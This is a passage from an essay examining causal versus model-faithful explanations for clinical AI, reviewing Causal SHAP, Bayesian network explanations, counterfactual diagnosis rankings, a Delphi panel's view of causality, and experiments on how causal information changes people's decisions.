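3. The software calculates Shapley values, using the graph to fill in missing features. It multiplies each value by the feature's share of the total effects, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction.

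The oxygen records show the weakness of the first step. With enough patients, PC would find that any two of severity, oxygen and death are related, even with the third held fixed. It would keep all three lines and couldn't give any of them a direction. But the direction between severity and oxygen determines whether oxygen helps or harms. IDA handles this uncertainty by considering every graph that fits the data, but the clinician still wouldn't know which one is right.

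The second step also has a weakness, because its estimated strengths are never negative. Severe illness raises the risk of death directly but also lowers it slightly, because sicker patients are given more oxygen. The method would add these two effects instead of subtracting the second from the first.

Ng and colleagues first tested Causal SHAP on artificial data in which smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drank, but coffee had no effect on cancer. The PC algorithm found the correct graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee an attribution of zero, whereas a standard version of SHAP gave it 1.95. For smoking and stress, Causal SHAP came closest of the six methods to the reference values the researchers obtained by running SHAP without coffee.

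Causal SHAP's score of zero for coffee is right if we want to know whether coffee causes cancer, but probably wrong if we want to know what the model did. Standard SHAP gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so its score of 1.95 for coffee suggests that the model was using coffee to help predict cancer. A developer who saw only the zero would not expect the predictions to go wrong for people who quit smoking but kept drinking coffee. Causal SHAP multiplies a description of the model by a description of the disease, and the result may not describe either accurately.

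The researchers also used two real datasets, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer. They added features to a model in order of their attributions and measured how well it distinguished patients from people without the disease. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP averaged 0.859 on the first dataset and 0.627 on the second. The next-best methods scored less than 0.001 lower on both, while results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the lead is negligible. The test also isn't suited to causal claims, because a feature can predict a disease very well without causing it.

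Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden variables, and they plan to try one that allows for them. Hidden variables matter a great deal in hospitals, where a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks may influence treatment without being recorded.

### Explaining a causal network

Another approach is to build the prediction model itself around a causal graph. A Bayesian network combines a graph with a table for each variable, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín) gives a textbook example in which pollution and smoking cause lung cancer, which in turn causes breathlessness and positive X-rays. In this example, about 1.2% of people have lung cancer, and a positive X-ray raises the probability to 5.0%.

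This inference runs from an effect to its cause. If someone tampered with the X-ray to make it look positive, the probability of cancer would stay at 1.2%, because the "do" operation removes the arrow from cancer to the X-ray. A single network can therefore be used to answer questions about both evidence and actions, as long as its arrows are causal. Babakov and colleagues warn that arrows learned from data often show only that variables are related.

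In a busy emergency department, a clinician can't trace probabilities through dozens of variables. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method for summarising a network's reasoning in three levels. Its example network predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, from what doctors can observe in the first ten minutes after an injured patient reaches hospital.

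1. The software removes each observation in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. It lists the most influential observations, separating those that support the prediction from those that count against it.
2. It shows the unobserved conditions that link the observations to the prediction, and how likely each of them is.
3. It shows which observations made each of these conditions more or less likely.

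One patient had an 11% risk of coagulopathy, somewhat above the average for trauma patients. The first level listed blood in the chest and reduced consciousness among the reasons for the increase, and normal lactate among the reasons against it. The second level named two linking conditions. The patient was 95% likely to have a normal oxygen supply to the tissues, but had a 49% chance of severe tissue injury. An attribution couldn't have shown these conditions, because neither was an input.

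The first level is less causal than it looks, because removing an observation measures how much it informs the prediction, not how it affects the patient. The same list includes at least 500 ml of fluids before arrival as a "very important" reason for the higher risk. Ambulance crews may give fluids because a patient is bleeding heavily, but fluids can also dilute the substances that make blood clot. The list doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and only dilution would be a reason to give less fluid.

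To test the explanations, the researchers showed ten real cases to 16 clinicians. Each clinician first assessed a case alone and then saw the prediction, with an explanation in half of the cases.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the explanation include at least half of the facts the clinician had considered important? | yes, for 71% of responses |
| Did explanations increase trust in the prediction? | no detectable difference |
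| Did clinicians judge coagulopathy more likely in patients who had it? | yes, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.048) |
| Did they judge it less likely in patients who did not have it? | no detectable difference |
| Did they change what they would do next? | no |
| Did they find the explanation clear? | yes, for 65% of explanations |

The 71% is generous because extra facts in an explanation weren't penalised, so a list of every observation would have scored 100%. The researchers chose only cases in which the model was right, so the trial couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject a wrong prediction. They also point out that the clinicians were very experienced and that trauma teams take much the same first steps whatever the prediction. The clinicians liked the short first level but found the third too complicated, which is unfortunate because the causal information is mainly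 in the second and third.

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate a treatment's effect from what its use indicates about the patient. In one of the paper's invented networks, visiting a certain beach can cause a skin disease, and visitors tend to use a certain sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the disease by 28 points. The explanation splits this figure into +32 points because the person has probably been to the beach and −4 points because the sunscreen itself gives a little protection. The same kind of explanation would have prevented the mistake about oxygen, and could show whether the ambulance crew's fluids were a sign of danger or a cause of it.

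In one experiment, 124 people, most with little or no experience of Bayesian networks, were randomly assigned to receive explanations in words, in coloured and animated diagrams, in both or in neither. Explanations improved scores by 0.21 to 0.51 marks per one-mark question when people judged how much an observation mattered, how observations affected each other's importance, or how much each path contributed. But explanations made no detectable difference when people had to apply what they had learned about the paths to a new observation. If understanding is the ability to draw the right inferences, as Nyrup and Robinson hold, the participants had only a partial understanding.

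Babakov and colleagues also recruited 124 members of the public, who reported better understanding and more trust after seeing an explanation. They all saw the prediction without an explanation first, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time with the problem. Nyberg and colleagues' method suits only small networks, because it describes every arrow on a path. Neither study involved clinicians making medical decisions.

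### Would the symptoms vanish if the disease were absent?

Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by how likely the patient is to have them. Richens and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should identify what is causing the symptoms. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient may well have emphysema, which is common among elderly smokers, but it is unlikely to explain these symptoms, so angina would be a better diagnosis.

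Their method takes the patient's symptoms and medical history, along with a Bayesian network in which risk factors cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms. For each disease, it calculates the "expected disablement", the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if someone cured that disease and left everything else alone:

expected disablement of D = Σ (number of symptoms that disappear) × P(this result | the patient's evidence, do(D = absent))

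The sum runs over every combination of symptoms that the patient might then have.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has both angina and acid reflux. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of people who have it and reflux causes it in 50%, independently of each other. Of 100 people with both diseases, 40 have pain from angina alone, 10 from reflux alone and 40 from both, while 10 have no pain. Among the 90 who have pain, curing angina would relieve 40 (44%) and curing reflux would relieve 10 (11%). Angina therefore ranks first, although the patient certainly has both diseases. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the calculation also accounts for how likely she is to have each disease.

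Curing one disease doesn't relieve the 40 people whose pain has two causes. Richens and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, "expected sufficiency", which counts the symptoms that would remain if every cause except the disease in question were removed. Of the 90 people, 80 would still have pain if only angina remained, and 50 would if only reflux remained. In practice, the two measures performed almost identically.

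These calculations need more than a graph, because they concern a patient who already has the symptom. A trial might show that a treatment lowers the proportion of people in pain by 10 percentage points. The treatment could do this by relieving 10 people in 100 and harming nobody, or by relieving 20 and causing pain in 10 others. Richens and colleagues assume that having a disease can bring on a symptom but never prevent one. This is reasonable for many diseases, but a trial that compares averages cannot confirm it.

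For the test, a separate group of doctors wrote 1,671 short descriptions of patients, each with a known disease. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them. The researchers compared these doctors with a conventional ranking by probability and with their own ranking. Both rankings used the same network. A list of possible diagnoses counted as correct if it included the true disease. For each patient, the programs listed as many diseases as the doctor did.

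| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.3% |

The causal ranking would have placed in the top quarter of the doctors. It ranked the true disease higher than the conventional ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in only 1.9%, with the largest improvement for rare diseases. Both rankings used the same network, so the whole gain came from querying it differently. However, the causal ranking put the right disease first only 2.5 percentage points more often. Most of the benefit was further down the list, where a doctor looks for alternatives to rule out.

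The test favours the method in some ways. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the network's probabilities, and other doctors wrote the cases, so both may reflect the same textbook picture of each disease. Real patients fit that picture less neatly, but Richens and colleagues preferred written cases because real patients' records may contain the wrong diagnosis. They also tested only the accuracy of the ranking's diagnoses. An explanation such as "Curing angina would probably relieve two of her three symptoms" sounds useful, but the study did not examine whether it would help a doctor.

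### When a causal explanation is achievable

Kyrimi's team would treat causality as critical wherever it is achievable. It is nearly always achievable for the causes of the model's output, but whether it is achievable for the causes of the outcome and the effects of treatment depends on four things.

A causal explanation needs a **defensible graph**. Clinicians must be able to justify both the arrows it includes and those it omits, since omitting an arrow is a claim that one thing doesn't influence another. An algorithm can suggest a graph, but as the oxygen records show, data alone may not determine the direction of the most important arrow.

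The hospital needs a record of confounders, the factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, from before the treatment began. Much of this information is in doctors' notes or was never recorded. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) proposes using AI to search health records for it. For each item, the AI would list the supporting evidence, the time it refers to, when staff recorded it, whether it was available when they chose the treatment, and its role in the causal analysis. This could catch the mistake of adjusting for a severity score from the day after treatment began, but an AI can't recover an impression that nobody wrote down.

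A causal explanation can rest on a randomised trial or evidence of comparable quality. In a large trial, random assignment makes the groups similar even in ways nobody measured, so the trial can establish a treatment's average effect without a full causal graph or a list of confounders. It is less informative about patients unlike those who took part, and usually can't show what caused one person's illness. Where no trial exists, researchers can analyse patient records as if they came from a trial, but their conclusions then depend on the causal graph and the measured confounders.

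A hospital may know from trials that oxygen helps, but a model trained only to predict death will still treat oxygen as a sign of danger. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) define "causability" as how well an explanation gives an expert a causal understanding. They argue that such an explanation must be based on a causal model, or on a link between the algorithm and a causal model, and that most machine-learning algorithms have no causal model.

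A designer can offer some causal information without rebuilding the model. If clinicians agree that sicker patients receive more oxygen, the ward display can show "oxygen: a sign of how ill she is, not a cause". This label requires only a small part of a causal graph. Estimating what would happen if a patient received less oxygen would take much stronger evidence.

Clinical tasks differ in how far they meet the four conditions.

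| Task | Causes of the outcome | Effects of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between drugs that large trials have compared | partly | achievable for patients like those in the trials |
| Diagnosing well-understood diseases from symptoms | achievable, if experts can build the network | only with separate evidence about treatments |
| Warning of deterioration on a ward | partly, because the underlying illness may not be among the inputs | achievable for a few treatments at most |
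| Finding disease in an image | rarely | not from the image alone |

Choosing a drug to prevent heart attacks is probably among the easiest cases for a causal explanation. Large trials have measured how much drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol lower the risk, so software can combine a patient's own risk with the average effect of each drug. "This drug would lower your risk from 20% to about 15%" is a causal statement, and a trial can support it.

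A causal explanation is much harder to give for the ward alarm. Staff adjust oxygen, fluids and drugs every few hours in response to the measurements the model uses, so each treatment both results from the patient's condition and affects it. The records also lack some comparisons, because responsible nurses don't withhold oxygen from patients who need it. A causal explanation may be possible for one well-studied decision, such as whether to start antibiotics, but not for all 55 features of a model like that of Brown and colleagues.

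Most image reading doesn't meet the conditions, and more data of the same kind would not help. The shadow on an X-ray is an effect of the tumour, so changing the pixels would alter the model's output but do nothing for the patient. Highlighting those pixels can therefore explain only the output. A radiologist can add that the tumour is blocking an airway and has caused part of the lung to collapse. This is a causal explanation of what the image shows, but it comes from the radiologist's knowledge of the body, which a model trained only to match images with diagnoses doesn't contain. An image can still serve as evidence within a causal network, as the positive X-ray did in the lung-cancer example, where experts had already mapped the disease's causes and effects.

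## Is causality critical whenever it can be achieved?

Kyrimi and colleagues think it is. Their argument takes up two sentences of the paper and has three steps.

1. Panel members rated causality lower partly because causal explanations are hard to produce.
2. An explanation is no less valuable for being hard to produce.
3. Causality is therefore critical wherever it is achievable.

The paper leaves the second step unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. The panel never voted on the conclusion.

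### From difficulty to importance

The experts' comments support the first step, although a developer could find causal explanations hard to produce and still give causality a 6. Causality fell only three people short of the threshold, so the researchers may well be right about what the panel would have said if it had not considered difficulty.

The second step is mostly sound, since a cure for dementia would be no less valuable for being hard to find. But when something is hard to do, people often get it wrong, and a false causal explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a correct one does an amount of good B, a wrong one does an amount of harm H, and p is the probability that it is correct. Giving the explanation is worthwhile only if

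p × B > (1 − p) × H

If acting on a wrong causal explanation would do twice as much harm as acting on a correct one would do good, the explanation must have more than a two-thirds chance of being correct before acting on it does more good than harm on average. "Achievable" must therefore mean that a reliable causal explanation is available.

The third step is the weakest because removing one reason for a low rating doesn't justify a high one. The panel also rated causality low because it matters only for some purposes and users, which remains true when causal explanations are easy to produce. A developer who suspects that the ward alarm used an oxygen reading from six hours ago has no use for an account of the patient's pneumonia, however reliable.

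The argument also proves too much, because it would make contrastive and counterfactual explanations critical wherever they are achievable. Kyrimi and colleagues recorded the same two reasons for those ratings, and "contrastive" got the same score as "causal". Software can nearly always compute a counterfactual about its own output, so every alarm would have to come with one, even for a nurse who has ten seconds to read it.

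The developers' comments about feasibility were especially about causality, which makes it more likely that difficulty lowered the rating of causality than that of contrast. But this doesn't show that people who need no causal information would need it if it were easier to produce. The researchers could at least find out how much difficulty mattered by asking the nine people who rated causality below 5 to rate it again as if a reliable causal explanation took no effort to produce.

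### The argument from action

A better argument for causality starts from what clinicians do.

1. Treating a patient is an intervention.
2. To choose between interventions, a clinician has to know what each would do to the patient, which is causal knowledge.
3. Clinicians use explanations to choose interventions.
4. Explanations for clinicians should therefore give causal information.

*Explainable AI in healthcare* defends the second premise with the example of a cardiologist who tells a patient that SCORE-2, a risk calculator, puts him at high risk of cardiovascular disease. The patient will want to know why his risk is high and what he could do about it. Software can work out which inputs would have to change to lower the calculated risk, but changing them might not lower his actual risk.

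The paper illustrates the danger with a model that predicts kidney disease, trained on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the patients, so they knew the true causes. The model was fairly accurate. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80% of the time. But the SHAP attributions were a poor guide to the causes.

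| Feature | In the attributions | In the simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | the strongest sign of kidney disease | has no effect; diabetes leads to both insulin and kidney disease |
| High blood pressure | much more important than smoking | a direct cause |
| Smoking | the least important feature | a cause, because it raises blood pressure |
| Age | older patients have a lower risk | age raises the risk |

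The result for age arises because every patient was in hospital. Old people are there for many reasons, whereas a young person in hospital is more likely to have a serious illness such as kidney disease. The pattern is real among hospital patients and helps the model predict, so a doctor would be wrong to reject the model because its result for age seems backwards. It would be a worse mistake to treat the attributions as advice and stop the insulin. A white-box model wouldn't prevent that second mistake, because its weights would reflect the same patterns.

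The simulation supports the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Clinicians need causal knowledge to choose a treatment, but they don't have to get it from the explanation. A cardiologist already knows from trials how much statins lower the risk of a heart attack. She uses the model to identify patients whose risk is high enough to need a statin. Similarly, the ward nurse calls the physician about a risk of 26% because she knows that physicians can help. An explanation has to include causal information only when the clinician doesn't already know what the available treatments would do.

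The third premise is only partly true. According to Van Dort and colleagues, clinicians mostly use explanations to check the model's output. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews in which cardiovascular clinicians did this, and many found that SHAP explanations matched their experience. One was pleased to see a high ranking for NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. NT-proBNP is a sign of heart failure rather than a cause, but the clinician could still use it to judge whether the prediction made sense.

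Other clinicians do want help choosing what to do. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses looked for information they could act on directly, while physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition. Some members of Kyrimi's panel wanted to ask "interventional" questions, which are about what effect an action would have.

Someone who only means to check a prediction may also end up acting on the explanation. The argument from action therefore supports a minimum requirement that any explanation listing a treatment as a reason make clear that the treatment may be a sign of illness. It supports a fuller causal explanation only where clinicians would use one to choose a treatment and don't already know the answer.

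### Decisions that need no causes of disease

One objection is that some uses of a model don't involve choosing a treatment. A nurse with two alarms, one at 26% and one at 45%, can go to the patient with the higher percentage first without knowing what is wrong with either patient.

This works for deciding whom to look at first, because the nurse can soon see the other patient. It fails when triage means allocating a scarce treatment. Suppose two patients need the only intensive-care bed and have these invented risks of death.

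| | On the ward | In intensive care | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Ranking patients by risk gives the bed to patient A, although patient B would benefit four times as much. The team needs to know how the bed would affect each patient, which is causal information, but it doesn't need to know what made either patient ill.

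Finding faults in a model is a better example of a use that doesn't require knowing what causes a disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that detects brain tumours in scans. A tool called ReX highlights parts of a scan that are enough to produce the model's answer. In one scan, it highlighted most of the tumour. In another, the model also gave the right answer, but ReX highlighted the patient's eyeball. Anyone can see that something is wrong there without knowing what causes brain tumours. The article adds that this fault is common in brain-imaging models, and that developers now often remove eyes and skulls from the images before training.

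The developer in this example does need to know what caused the model's output. So whether fault-finding is an exception to the importance of causality depends on which causes we mean.

Clinicians also report that explanations are useful in imaging, where software can rarely identify causes of disease. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, found that explanations seemed useful to clinicians in 20 of 22 assessments. These assessments are mostly opinions, and more than half of the studies didn't look at usefulness. But if every explanation needed causal information about disease, we would expect more clinicians to have noticed that it was missing.

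### Is an accurate model enough?

A more radical objection is that an accurate model needs no explanation of any kind, a position philosophers call reliabilism. Its supporters compare models to drugs, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications from both sides of this debate, found no consensus and no trend towards one.

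The aspirin example shows that doctors can treat patients without knowing a drug's mechanism, but not that they can do so without knowing its effect. Doctors knew that taking aspirin relieves pain, which is causal knowledge. An accurate risk model provides neither the mechanism nor the effect of a treatment. A nurse may know that about a quarter of patients with a score of 26% deteriorate and still not know what would prevent it.

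A trial of the ward alarm itself would provide some causal knowledge. If a hospital introduced the alarm on randomly chosen wards and fewer patients died there, we would know that using it saves lives, even if nobody could explain its predictions. Reliabilists are right that this would be enough to decide whether to install the alarm. But the trial wouldn't show whether a particular patient should receive more oxygen.

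The review agrees with the critics of mandatory explanation and adds a comparison with idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause. Patients can give informed consent to treatment for these diseases, so the review concludes that an unexplained diagnosis from an AI system is no greater obstacle to consent. The comparison is persuasive about the causes of illness, which doctors can often manage without knowing. Most people with high blood pressure have no single identifiable cause for it, and doctors treat them successfully because trials have shown what the drugs do. Doctors still need to know what treatments do in order to choose well among them.

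The review also points out that explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. The same is true of causal models. But developers rarely know whether they have found the best possible model of either kind, and a model's measured accuracy depends on how hospitals treated the patients in its data. The pneumonia model discussed earlier predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because they had received more aggressive care. If a hospital relied on the model and stopped giving them that care, the predictions for them would become badly wrong. A model that correctly represented the effect of the care could take the change into account.

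In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects to the comparison with drugs for another reason. He argues that evidence that a model is accurate carries over to new settings less well than evidence from a randomised trial of a drug's effects. Another hospital may label its data differently, have different patients or use different cameras. He cites a study of models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, many of which relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

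A reliabilist could answer that hospitals should retest the model wherever they use it, which seems necessary anyway. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well elsewhere. He prefers to build models that clinicians can interpret, which should make it easier to notice when one relies on shoulders. That reliance, like the fault in the tumour model, is a cause of the model's output, so his argument gives little support to the claim that explanations must describe the causes of disease.

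### Present and future patients

Causal explanations may also help future patients more than the patient they are about. Suppose an analysis shows that moving patients between wards at night makes them more likely to deteriorate, because information gets lost in the handover between teams. The hospital can stop non-urgent moves at night, but this won't help a patient who has already been moved and whose alarm is sounding now. She needs treatment, and stopping to read about handovers would delay the nurse.

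Grote discusses only the use of models in clinics, not how opaque models hinder scientific inquiry. The distinction is useful here because discovering a cause is different from using one that is already known. New discoveries mostly help later patients, while today's patients benefit from discoveries that researchers made with earlier ones, including every trial result that a doctor relies on.

Some past causes also matter for treatment. If the woman is ill because of a reaction to a drug, staff must stop giving it to her. Others matter to her or her family even if nobody can change them, since people often want to know why something happened. But when a cause would not affect her care and nobody at the bedside has asked about it, the explanation belongs in a report to hospital managers.

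This may be another reason the panel disagreed about causality, since a researcher who hopes to learn from the model has more use for causes than a nurse thinking about her next alarm.

### Faithful to the model but misleading about the patient

Causality can conflict with faithfulness, which the panel rated as essential. In the kidney model, no single number can describe insulin's role in both the model and the disease. The statement "The insulin prescription raised this patient's score" is faithful to the model but suggests that insulin is harmful. A contribution of zero, like the one Causal SHAP gave coffee, would misrepresent the model, because the prescription did raise the score.

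CHAI's article gives a less obvious example. A model warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the main reason. A clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the explanation, because the model could be relying on a coincidental pattern in its training data. In the article's words, explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". CHAI still trusts clinicians to decide how useful explanations are once they understand this danger.

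Building the distinction into the display would be safer than relying on every clinician to remember it. The software could show two statements under separate headings.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Why the model gave this score | The insulin prescription raised the score most. |
| What this means for the patient | Insulin is a sign of diabetes, which can damage the kidneys. This score is not a reason to stop it. |

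The first statement comes from the explanation software and has to be faithful to the model, while the second comes from medical knowledge and has to be true of the patient. Clinicians could write the second kind in advance, one note per feature, so a model with 55 features would need at most 55. They shouldn't try to give a causal effect for every feature, because, as *Explainable AI in healthcare* points out, the conditions for estimating one typically hold for at most one variable in a model.

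Two statements take longer to read than one. For an urgent alarm, the software could show the second statement only for treatments, since a nurse or physician might be tempted to change them. For the ward patient, it would show the second statement for oxygen but not for breathing rate or lactate.

Separating the statements also shows a problem with treating "causal" as an attribute of explanations. Kyrimi and colleagues define an explanation as giving the reason for a particular output, and only the first statement does that. If "causal" refers to the causes of the output, it adds little to "faithful". If it refers to the patient, it describes medical information that should accompany the explanation. Such information can be critical, but a designer who treats it as part of the explanation will be tempted to change the attributions to look like medical advice.

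The conflict disappears if the model is built around a correct causal graph, because a faithful explanation of its reasoning then also describes the disease. If the graph is wrong, a faithful explanation will be wrong about the patient, and clinicians may find it more convincing because it is presented in terms of cause and effect.

### Does causal information improve decisions?

The case for causal information has so far assumed that people use it well. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in four online experiments with members of the American public. Participants chose the best advice for someone in an everyday situation. Some saw only the question, while others also saw the relevant causes, either as text or as a diagram with arrows.

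In the first experiment, the question was about advice for a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. She could take a half-hour walk every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid going out with friends, or watch less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to this and two other questions.

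| Question | Participants | Without causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | general public | 88.8% | 80.1% (diagram) |
| Controlling type 2 diabetes | people without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
| Controlling type 2 diabetes | people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% (diagram) |
| Making retirement savings safer | general public | 70.3% | 58.0% (text or diagram) |

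Causal information helped people with an unfamiliar problem but made them worse at familiar ones. In a repeat of the first two questions, it lowered the share who felt very confident from 83% to 70% for the weight question, and raised it from 42% to 69% for the diabetes question among people without diabetes. The participants could understand causal information, since about 80% of their answers were correct when the questions were about imaginary machines, robots and aliens.

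The evidence about experience is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 23 people in the diabetes experiment had type 2 diabetes, so their drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The benefit for people without diabetes appeared twice with the same question, but there was no clear benefit with a different question about preventing diabetes.

*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) investigated why causal information can do harm. The researchers gave 337 people four questions about health and money and asked them to explain their choices. People answered 61.6% of the questions correctly without causal information, 53.5% when it was presented as text and 50.1% when it was presented as a diagram. One of the researchers, David Lagnado, also helped lead the Delphi study.

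Participants combined the information with their own experience, preferences and views about what is practical. One chose exercise over medication because "I feel that we're overmedicating people". Participants given text tended to do worse if their beliefs partly matched the information, while those given diagrams tended to do better if they relied only on the information. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it takes effort to reconcile new information with partly different beliefs. This is plausible, but the study was exploratory, and people who reason differently may also differ in other ways.

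The answers to the weight question suggest another explanation. The share of people who chose the weekend walk rose from 9.1% without the diagram to 14.5% with it. The diagram's plus and minus signs showed whether each cause raised or lowered weight, but not how much difference half an hour of walking a week would make. The argument from action requires knowing what each available option would do, and a list of general causes doesn't provide that. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite later research in which narrowly targeted causal information improved decisions, while additional information made them worse. A causal explanation therefore probably has to be selective to be useful.

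It is hard to say whether clinicians would react like the people who found the topic familiar. Clinicians have firm beliefs about their field, which new causal information might disturb. But they also know much more about it than the public does, whereas participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about diabetes than other people scored slightly worse when Zheng and colleagues tested them.

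The studies with clinicians don't settle whether causality is critical whenever it can be achieved. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten Italian specialists in infectious diseases or emergency medicine each looked at ten real COVID-19 cases, with predictions of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. For each case, they saw three explanations, which were a Bayesian network, a SHAP chart, and a small decision tree made with the AraucanaXAI method.

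The network got the lowest ratings both for being easy to understand and for helping with the decision. Two clinicians who commented aloud as they worked often skipped it. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. SHAP was the favourite in 72% of the infectious-disease specialists' assessments and 44% of the emergency specialists'.

The low ratings don't necessarily count against causal explanations. A Bayesian network is causal only if its arrows represent causal relationships, and the researchers list causal models among the methods they did not test. The ratings may reflect a confusing display or too little training. They are also a poor guide to which explanation helps, because the specialists agreed with 86% of the predictions even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half were wrong.

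Kyrimi's team came closest to testing causal explanations with clinicians in their earlier trauma trial. They found no effect on what the clinicians planned to do next, but the trial also left the clinicians little to decide.

A better experiment would use a treatment whose effect is not obvious, since few doctors would stop a patient's insulin because of an attribution chart. One group of clinicians would see only an attribution. A second would also see a note that the treatment is a sign of illness, and a third would see a reliable estimate of the effect of changing the treatment. The researchers could compare how often each group chose the better treatment and how long they took.
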